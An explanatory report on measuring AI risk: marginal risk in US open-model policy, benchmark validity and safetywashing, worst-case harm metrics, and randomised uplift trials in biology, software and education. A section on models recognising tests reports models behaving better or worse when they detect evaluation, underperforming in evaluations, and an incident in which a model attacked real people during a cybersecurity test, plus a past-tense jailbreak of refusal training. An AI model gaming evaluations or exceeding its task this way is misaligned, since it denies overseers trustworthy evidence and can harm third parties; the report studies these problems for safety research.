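The US government used marginal risk to decide whether to restrict open models. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a report on them in July 2024, in response to a 2023 executive order. The agency recommended that the government monitor these models but not mandate restrictions (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA's *Background* chapter applies the idea to benefits as well as risks, and sets three conditions. A risk counts as marginal only if it differs between open and closed models, is greater than the risk from smaller models and other technology such as search engines, and would come from future releases, beyond what published weights already make possible. In the phishing example, only the £5 million would count under the last condition. That condition is sensible for a rule that can affect only future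 releases. But if officials applied it to every new model, the baseline would move with each release, which is the same problem that worries critics of the companies.

NTIA anticipated part of this objection, writing that distributing an unsafe open model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist, and that governments should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. Most of the companies and civil society groups that commented on the plan supported a marginal analysis, but they didn't all name the same baseline. Meta wanted comparisons with older technology and closed models, while the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, also wanted smaller models included.

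NTIA's recommendation rested more on a lack of evidence than on a finding that the risk was low. In its report, NTIA acknowledged that quantifying marginal risks and benefits is "extremely difficult", even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do (quoted in Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). It also warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after the model's release.

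NTIA therefore proposed that the government collect evidence and remain ready to act. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, this included tracking how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. AISI has now measured that lag for cyberattacks at four to seven months. NTIA left the government to develop its own benchmarks for action, so the report doesn't settle whether this lag is short enough to justify restrictions.

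## Whether a test measures the harm it names

A comparison with a baseline is only as reliable as the measurements being compared, and for a new model those measurements are mostly test scores. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. A test called "bias" or "truthfulness" can have low construct validity even if it is popular, precise and cheap to run.

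Construct validity is easy to confuse with reliability and external validity. *Reliability* is whether repeating a test gives the same result. *External validity is* the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained. If the company repeats the homework tutor's dialect test next week and finds the same eight-point gap, the test is reliable. But if a language model wrote the dialect questions and filled them with stereotypes, as Dunlap and McCoy's findings suggest it might, the test has poor construct validity, because it measures how the tutor responds to a caricature of the dialect. Even with well-written questions, external validity could be poor, because real pupils type incomplete questions without punctuation and then lose patience.

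### Two good tests of stereotyping can disagree

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who test AI systems should learn from social scientists, who have measured contested ideas such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. They separate four levels. The first is the broad concept, including everything people might mean by it. The second is a precise definition, which must explain how the concept shows up in things people can observe. The third is the measuring instrument, such as a set of questions with scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements it produces.

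Two teams could take "stereotyping" through the four levels as follows. The first team's test resembles CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark built from pairs of sentences, and the second team's resembles part of another benchmark, BBQ. The definitions and results are invented.

| Level | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by "stereotyping" | The same |
| Precise definition | The model gives a higher probability to a sentence when it matches a stereotype | The model assumes something about a person because of their group, with no other evidence |
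| Instrument | 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name | 1,000 questions about two people that nobody could answer from the information given |
| Measurement | The model favours the stereotyped sentence in 65% of pairs, where 50% would be neutral | The model gives the stereotyped answer to 2% of questions |

The first team reports a serious problem and the second reports almost none, though neither has made a mistake. A developer could produce this pattern by training a model to reply that it doesn't have enough information, while leaving its learned associations intact. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe something similar in real models, which are fairly easy to train not to make harmful statements about a group but still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they connect with different people.

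Which result matters depends on how the tutor is used. The second test is more relevant if pupils ask the tutor direct questions about people. If the tutor writes its own word problems and the engineers in them are always men, the first test is more likely to detect that.

The two teams at least wrote their definitions down. Wallach and colleagues complain that benchmark makers often go straight from a broad concept to building a test, without spelling out what the concept covers. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, another widely used benchmark, both give a general definition of a stereotype but leave crowdworkers (people hired online to do small tasks) to work out the details. One crowdworker might count a true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and another might not, so the final score mixes their definitions.

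Writing a definition down also lets people without technical training object to it. In an example about text that demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues imagine a member of one of the groups pointing out that the definition leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". That person would find the omission much harder to spot in scoring software.

### Safety tests that track general ability

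Nobody can check a stereotyping score against the true amount of stereotyping, so Wallach and colleagues recommend looking for several kinds of indirect evidence. The score should agree with other good tests of stereotyping, predict something outside the test (such as user complaints), and not depend on things it isn't meant to measure. Some mathematics benchmarks have failed the last check because models' scores depended partly on how often particular numbers appeared in their training data.

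In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a version of that check on dozens of safety benchmarks. They first gave each model a general capability score, using a statistical method that finds the main pattern in the models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on general capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

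| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | The model doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, questions that supply the answer | The model isn't biased | 77% |
| CrowS-Pairs | The model doesn't favour stereotypes | 29% |
| BBQ, questions that don't supply the answer | The model isn't biased | −37% |
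| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just agree with the user | −67% |

For comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 82%. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A company could therefore raise its "safety" scores by training a larger model and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

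The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions whose answers are stated in the text, but only as a contrast to questions that the text leaves unanswered. A model mainly needs to read carefully to answer the first kind. Ren and colleagues found that developers, including Google DeepMind, nevertheless reported results on those questions as a measure of safety.

Results also differed between the two real stereotype tests in the table. More capable models tended to do slightly better on CrowS-Pairs and worse on BBQ's unanswerable questions. With 26 models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so this is at most a hint that the tests rank models differently.

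A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a test is invalid. Models may become more truthful as they become more capable, in which case a better TruthfulQA score still reflects a benefit to users, but it isn't evidence that anyone has worked on truthfulness in particular. Ren and colleagues also tested older models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to the leading open models of early 2024, and a range that wide makes almost any two abilities look related. The same benchmarks could behave quite differently among today's best models, which are much closer together in capability.

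### Reviews of benchmark quality

The problem extends beyond safety tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles presenting these benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions because they are meant to measure ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

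Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many recycled older benchmarks or human exams, which saves work but can distort the result. For example, students take the AIME, a mathematics contest, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers. Recycled questions are also more likely to have been in the model's training data.

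Only 16% of the articles in the review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was a real difference or chance. The exact percentages are uncertain because two experts who coded the same article agreed only moderately, but it's very unlikely that most of the articles used these methods.

Claims of benefit have the same weakness. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, health care and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful. One recurring mistake was to treat short-term or AI-assisted performance as a lasting skill. A pupil who solves every algebra problem with an AI tutor may be no better at algebra later without it, and a test of the tutor's accuracy can't detect this. The 28 chosen cases show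 that systems with good scores can disappoint in use, but not how often this happens.

### What an average hides

Even a test with a sound definition of harm can mislead if its makers report only the average. Two chatbots might each answer 1,000 questions from distressed users, with judges rating the harm in each answer from 0 to 100. The first chatbot is slightly tactless in every answer and always scores 2. The second gives 980 answers that score 0 and 20 that score 100, for example because they encourage someone to hurt themselves. Both chatbots average 2, but if we average only the worst 5% of each chatbot's answers, the first still scores 2 and the second scores 40.

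Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply this idea to eleven models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rate every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then combines the four ratings into one:

combined harm = 1 − (1 − bias)(1 − unfairness)(1 − ethics)(1 − unreliability)

The combined score approaches 1 quickly, which makes bad answers hard to tell from terrible ones. The researchers therefore convert it to a logarithmic scale with no practical ceiling. An answer rated 0.5 for bias and 0 for everything else gets about 0.7 on that scale, while one rated 0.9 on two counts gets about 4.6.

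| Model | Average score | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

The worst answers contribute most to the total score of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 45 prompts account for just over half of its total, compared with about a fifth of Llama's. As models improve, more of the remaining harm may come from a few bad answers, and an average will be a less useful measure of it.

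Abhishek and colleagues go further and say that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst answers. Their main results don't really support this. Of the eleven models, no two with similar averages differ by that much, and the models rank in the same order by worst answers as by average, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. So the average was a good guide to which models had the worst answers, though it didn't show how bad those answers were.

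SHARP states that it is not intended to estimate real-world harm rates, and there are good reasons to accept this. The researchers chose prompts for their sensitivity rather than how often people ask them. The judges rate text, and nobody checks whether readers were harmed. A model can earn a low harm score by refusing to help, even when a person needed an answer. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best. The judging was blind, but a model might still prefer answers that resemble its own.

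### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests before release and in the real world. They give three reasons for the gap.

Many benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't accurately measure the capability they are meant to. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may pick the right option through a shortcut that wouldn't help it answer the same question in a conversation.

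Their second reason concerns external validity. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. This is strong evidence because the researchers changed only one thing and benchmark scores didn't reflect the effect. Another study found unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had scored well. This is weaker evidence without a rate, since almost any system or doctor would make some mistakes in 300,000 attempts. A similar gap has appeared between biology benchmarks and laboratory results.

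The third reason is that testers can't think of everything. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers bypassed some of that training by putting the request in the past tense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that most tests examine one model in isolation, but a model in use may interact with other AI systems and with people whose goals are vague.

### Models that recognise tests

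Language models can often detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could be missed before a model's release.

Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves as it would have otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic has published plenty about recognition but very little about its effect on behaviour. Anthropic did report that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But that figure doesn't show whether the choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

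Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of those it takes for tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Its developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the true rate. If the next version recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 1.1%, which would look like an improvement even though the model still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks.

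There is some evidence that models behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Telling the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same thing made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

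Models can also behave worse in tests than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect explanations shifting them in opposite directions. This may be compatible with the Fable result, because the line in that experiment stated both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. If so, a model's beliefs about what the testers want affect its results more than whether it suspects a test.

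A developer therefore can't correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is somewhat worse than the score. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but bad behaviour is still important evidence, even if the model thought nothing was at stake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that makes this mistake can hurt real people while believing that it is only taking a test.

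OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who look for failures. It acknowledges that each method has limitations. Monitoring real use helps most with the problem of models recognising tests, because there is no test to recognise, but it starts only once people are relying on the model.

### When an imperfect test is good enough

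An imperfect test can be good enough for ranking models or ruling out a danger, under certain conditions. A developer might point out that school exams and crime statistics also have serious flaws, and people still make sensible decisions with them. Wallach and colleagues respond to a similar argument, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work", by saying that this is no longer sufficient now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Their response is slightly too broad, because some decisions need only a rough measurement.

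Ranking models by their test scores works when the test's flaws affect all the models about equally and the difference between scores is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the school district tests two tutors on the same slightly artificial dialect questions, and one explains 82% correctly and the other 65%. The district can reasonably prefer the first, even though neither percentage would hold exactly in a classroom. It should be more careful if one company had trained its tutor on similar questions, or if one tutor was much better at recognising when it was being tested. Ranking also fails when people disagree about what they are ranking. If one model does better on sentence pairs and the other on unanswerable questions, more data won't settle which one stereotypes less.

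A test can rule out a danger when the model fails at something the harm requires. If a model can't write a fluent sentence in Welsh, even after skilled testers have fine-tuned it and given it every help, then criminals won't get convincing Welsh scam emails out of it. It helps that the test is much simpler than real fraud, because a model that fails the easy part will fail the whole. But the testers must have got the best out of the model, and Bengio and colleagues note that in experiments models have sometimes underperformed during evaluations. The conclusion also covers only that version of the model with those tools, and models fail such tests less often as they improve.

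The same reasoning doesn't work for behaviour. A model that never encouraged self-harm in 1,000 test conversations has shown that it can behave well, but it might still encourage self-harm in other conversations. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations on average, a test of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, assuming the test conversations are just like real ones.

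Neither use of a test measures the size of a harm. The district could use the dialect questions to choose the better tutor and still not know how many pupils would fall behind, because estimating that also requires converting a score into a probability of harm.

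## What people can do with a model that they could not do without it

A model's effects depend on what people manage to do with it, which a test score for the model alone doesn't measure. *Uplift* is the improvement in what people achieve with a model over what they achieve without it. Suppose 6 of 100 novices succeed at a hard task with a chatbot, and 2 of another 100 succeed with only a search engine. The uplift is 4 percentage points, or a factor of three.

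If 64 percent of people had succeeded with the chatbot and 60 percent without it, the difference would still be 4 percentage points, but the ratio would be only 1.07. The same difference produces a larger ratio, and so sounds more dramatic, when few people succeed without help. Estimating total harm or benefit requires the difference, because 4 points means 40 more successes for every 1,000 people who try, whatever the starting rate.

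Researchers often report an *odds ratio* instead of the ratio of success rates. The odds are successes divided by failures, and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. The two ratios are close when success is rare but not when it is common. If a model raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, the ratio of success rates is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4.

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses it for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next. The word also suggests a positive effect, but a model can make people worse at a task.

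### Why a benchmark can't measure uplift

A benchmark tests a model without users, so it can't show what people would have achieved on their own. A model could score 100% and provide no uplift if its users ask the wrong questions, fail to carry out good advice, or would have found the answers anyway.

A randomised trial compares people who work with a model to people who work without it. Because researchers assign the model at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. Comparing people who already use a model with people who don't gives much weaker evidence, since the users may be keener or more skilled to begin with.

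*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Biology was the most common subject of the studies they discussed, and others included software and medicine. Half of them had 110 participants or fewer. Other researchers have run experiments on persuasion, and for cyberattacks some assessors ask experts to estimate the uplift.

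The interviews also show why these trials are harder to run than drug trials. People in the control group can easily open a chatbot, whereas they usually can't get an experimental drug. There is no placebo, so participants know which group they are in, which may make them try harder or give up sooner. The model may also change during the trial. One researcher noticed that a model refused many more requests after an update. In a three-month trial, such a change would mean that early and late participants had used different products.

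### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 asked whether models help novices with biology that could be misused, and their headline results seem to conflict.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the same problem sets, and the novices did better than the experts on three of them when using models.

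The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), came from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions. The tasks were a harmless stand-in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

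| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure of success | Correct answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Without models | About 5% | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) |
| With models | Over 17% | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) |
| Reported effect | Odds ratio of 4.16 | Ratio of 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

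The 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues say novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models, but that figure is an odds ratio and overstates the change in accuracy, which rose about three and a half times.

That is still a large effect, although the design was weaker than a full randomised trial. Ten of the 57 novices did the written and multiple-choice problems, which made up six of the eight sets. They switched between working with and without models from task to task, in a fixed pattern. This controls for differences in ability between people, but six of the eight results still depend on the performance of ten people.

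In the laboratory trial, the two groups' results differed by one person. Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no evidence on its main measure that models helped. How strongly it suggests that they didn't help depends on how many people took part.

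### What a trial of this size can detect

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose that models truly triple the success rate in the laboratory, from 6.6% to about 20%, and that each group has 77 people. The power can be worked out with a normal approximation, which treats chance variation as a bell curve:

1. The true difference is 13.4 percentage points.
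2. If both groups had the same underlying success rate (13.3%, the average of the two), the difference between them would still vary by chance, with a standard error of about 5.5 points.
3. At the usual 5% level, a one-sided test like the one in the trial counts a lead as significant only if it is larger than 1.645 × 5.5, or about 9 points.
4. With a true difference of 13.4 points and a standard error of about 5.4, the model group's lead would exceed 9 points about 79% of the time.

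Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%, so this trial could reliably detect only a tripling. By the same calculation, it had about a 39% chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues report similar figures of 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. They would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

The trial had less statistical power than planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than experts and pilot tests had suggested. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide.

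The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that models had no effect.

However, the trial does rule out a gain in percentage points as large as forecasters predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 47 experts in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Hong and colleagues report that the survey's forecast was 12% success without models and 27% with them, a difference of 15 points. So few people in either group of the trial succeeded that a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +6 points, well below the forecast. The trial can't exclude the forecast ratio of 2.25, but total harm depends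 on the difference, so it was reasonable for people to lower their estimates of the risk from novices with these models. Writing for METR, one of the trial's senior authors says that several did, somewhat.

### Signs of a smaller effect

Counting only the people who finished all three core tasks is a crude measure, because someone who nearly finished the last one counts the same as someone who never started. The model group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

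Hong and colleagues later fitted a single statistical model to the data from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that access to AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive.

This estimate uses more of the data, since many more people succeeded at the easier tasks. But the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results, which gave them more freedom to find a pattern, and the interval is still consistent with no effect. A modest benefit seems more likely than none. If 1.4 is also right for the core sequence, the trial had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting the effect on its main measure.

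An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the same problem to a greater degree. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common biology task. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, its group would still lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had succeeded.

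Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop seeking statistical significance in uplift studies and instead record in detail how people use the model and where they get stuck. This is good advice for learning how a model helps people, but a government that needs to know how many more people could succeed with a model will still need larger trials.

### How both results can be right

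The two February studies measured different things. A task on a computer is finished once the answer is correct, but in a laboratory a novice also has to do the physical work. Suppose that over eight weeks 80% of people with only the internet find a workable plan and 95% of people with models do, but that only 8% of either group have the manual skill to complete it. The success rate would then rise only from 6.4% to 7.6%.

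The internet group in the laboratory trial also had a lot of time to catch up, because participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because techniques are easier to copy from video than from text. An early version of the Los Alamos study's set-up used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

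Different models can't explain much of the contrast, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The numbers are also closer than they look. If accuracy starts at 5%, the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to an ordinary ratio of about 2.4, slightly below the top of the laboratory trial's interval.

Lack of manual skill wasn't the only obstacle in the laboratory, though. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the model group's conversations and notebooks for one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 56 people the original analysis counted as having requested the right materials, many had requested several options, and only 29 went on to use an approach that could have worked, according to their notebooks. Twelve people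 completed the task, or 41% of those 29. The original count implied a success rate about half as high, which suggested that most had failed at the bench.

The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Their analysis doesn't show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice, but it weakens the argument that lack of hands-on skill will keep uplift low however good models become.

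### What carries over to the world outside

The Active Site trial may understate what people can do with models now. The models it tested are more than a year old, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a photograph. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. More practice might help, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that the heaviest users did better at growing cells.

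Neither study tested experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. They also start from a higher success rate, so even a small relative improvement could mean a large absolute increase. The trial's senior author thinks researchers should start piloting studies of experts now, though experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

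Other features of the trial may have made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to combine their separate tasks into one project. The models also had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial doesn't measure uplift from a product with working safeguards.

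Ethics limits what any such trial can measure. Researchers can't let novices make a dangerous virus, and they can't recruit terrorists, so they use harmless tasks and volunteers with different motives. They also have to pick one route to the harm, and as one researcher told Paskov and colleagues, finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

Even a sound result goes out of date quickly. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The senior author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. That could work for a closed model, whose developer can add safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not for open weights, which nobody can withdraw after release.

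*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval, not just whether it was significant. It also sets the threshold for new claims at a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold would prevent some false alarms but make real effects easier to miss, which could be the worse mistake when the capability is dangerous. In a trial the size of Active Site's, the chance of detecting a tripling would fall from about 79% to about 45%.

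### Later trials of dangerous uses

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants, none of them experts, wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

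The researchers decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and equaled at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and Gupta and colleagues say that a repeat test then found no uplift above the threshold.

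The graders also judged the quality of the model's instructions, and in each of the four fields at least 19% of the plans written with its help earned an expert-level rating. The comparison with the control group showed material uplift in only one field, but an assessor who looked only at the model's output would have concluded that it was dangerous in all four.

This is strong evidence about planning, although the developer tested its own model. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimates of whether they would succeed are expert opinion.

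Another developer, Reflection, compared its model Beam with a different baseline, the rival open model Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise in which novices used one model or the other. The Beam users scored lower, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even a reliable result would measure only Beam's marginal risk compared with Kimi K3, not whether either model is safe. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

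### Programmers who felt faster

Claims about benefits need the same comparison. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers to work on real tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI, according to Willison's summary of the trial. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. But the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026).

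The result is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them, but it is much weaker evidence about programmers in general. These 16 people knew their own projects extremely well, so a model probably had less to add, and the tools they used are now almost two years old.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR reports the change in time per task, where a minus sign means that people worked faster with AI:

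| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR warns that the follow-up figures are unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

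Holding back tasks from a trial can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the saving on the other seven is 14%. Randomisation still gives an unbiased estimate for those seven tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

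When developers drop tasks after randomisation, the tasks done with AI are no longer comparable to those done without it. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If developers abandon the slowest of their no-AI tasks, the remaining ones will make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are more likely too low than too high. That seems right, but the conclusion relies on interviews and on reasoning about who dropped out, since both follow-up intervals are consistent with no effect. If this is some evidence that AI helps programmers, then the 1.4-fold estimate is also some evidence that it helps novices in a laboratory. In both cases the best guess is a benefit, the interval is consistent with no effect, and there are reasons to think the study understated the effect.

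In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers and were faster with AI agents. The difference was statistically significant, but all five co-authored the study and knew when they were using AI, so their expectations may have affected how they worked.

The nearest evidence on the homework tutor is a trial with 2,379 university students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, compared sections of the same course with and without an AI tutor. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, but this was significant only at the looser 10% level, so its exact size is uncertain. Students with the tutor also took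 part much less in the course's online learning system, which may be why their grades fell. Testing the tutor's answers would not have detected this drop in participation.

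## Turning test scores into estimates of harm

A trial can show how much a model helps people with one task, but not how much harm follows when thousands of people can use it. To estimate that harm, assessors build a *risk model*, a chain of steps leading to the harm, with a quantity or probability for each step. They can measure only a few of these numbers, and most of the rest come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates.

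### A cyberattack in six numbers

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, give a simple example. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to staff at a large American company, gets into its systems and installs malicious software (malware). The group then steals data or money, or demands a ransom. Six numbers describe the risk:

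1. the number of groups that would carry out this kind of attack (actors)
2. the number of attempts each group makes in a year
3. the probability that the phishing gets a group into the company's systems (p1)
4. the probability that it then develops and installs working malware (p2)
5. the probability that it then achieves its aims (p3)
6. the damage from each successful attack

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so an assessor can multiply them:

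expected yearly loss = actors × attempts × p1 × p2 × p3 × damage

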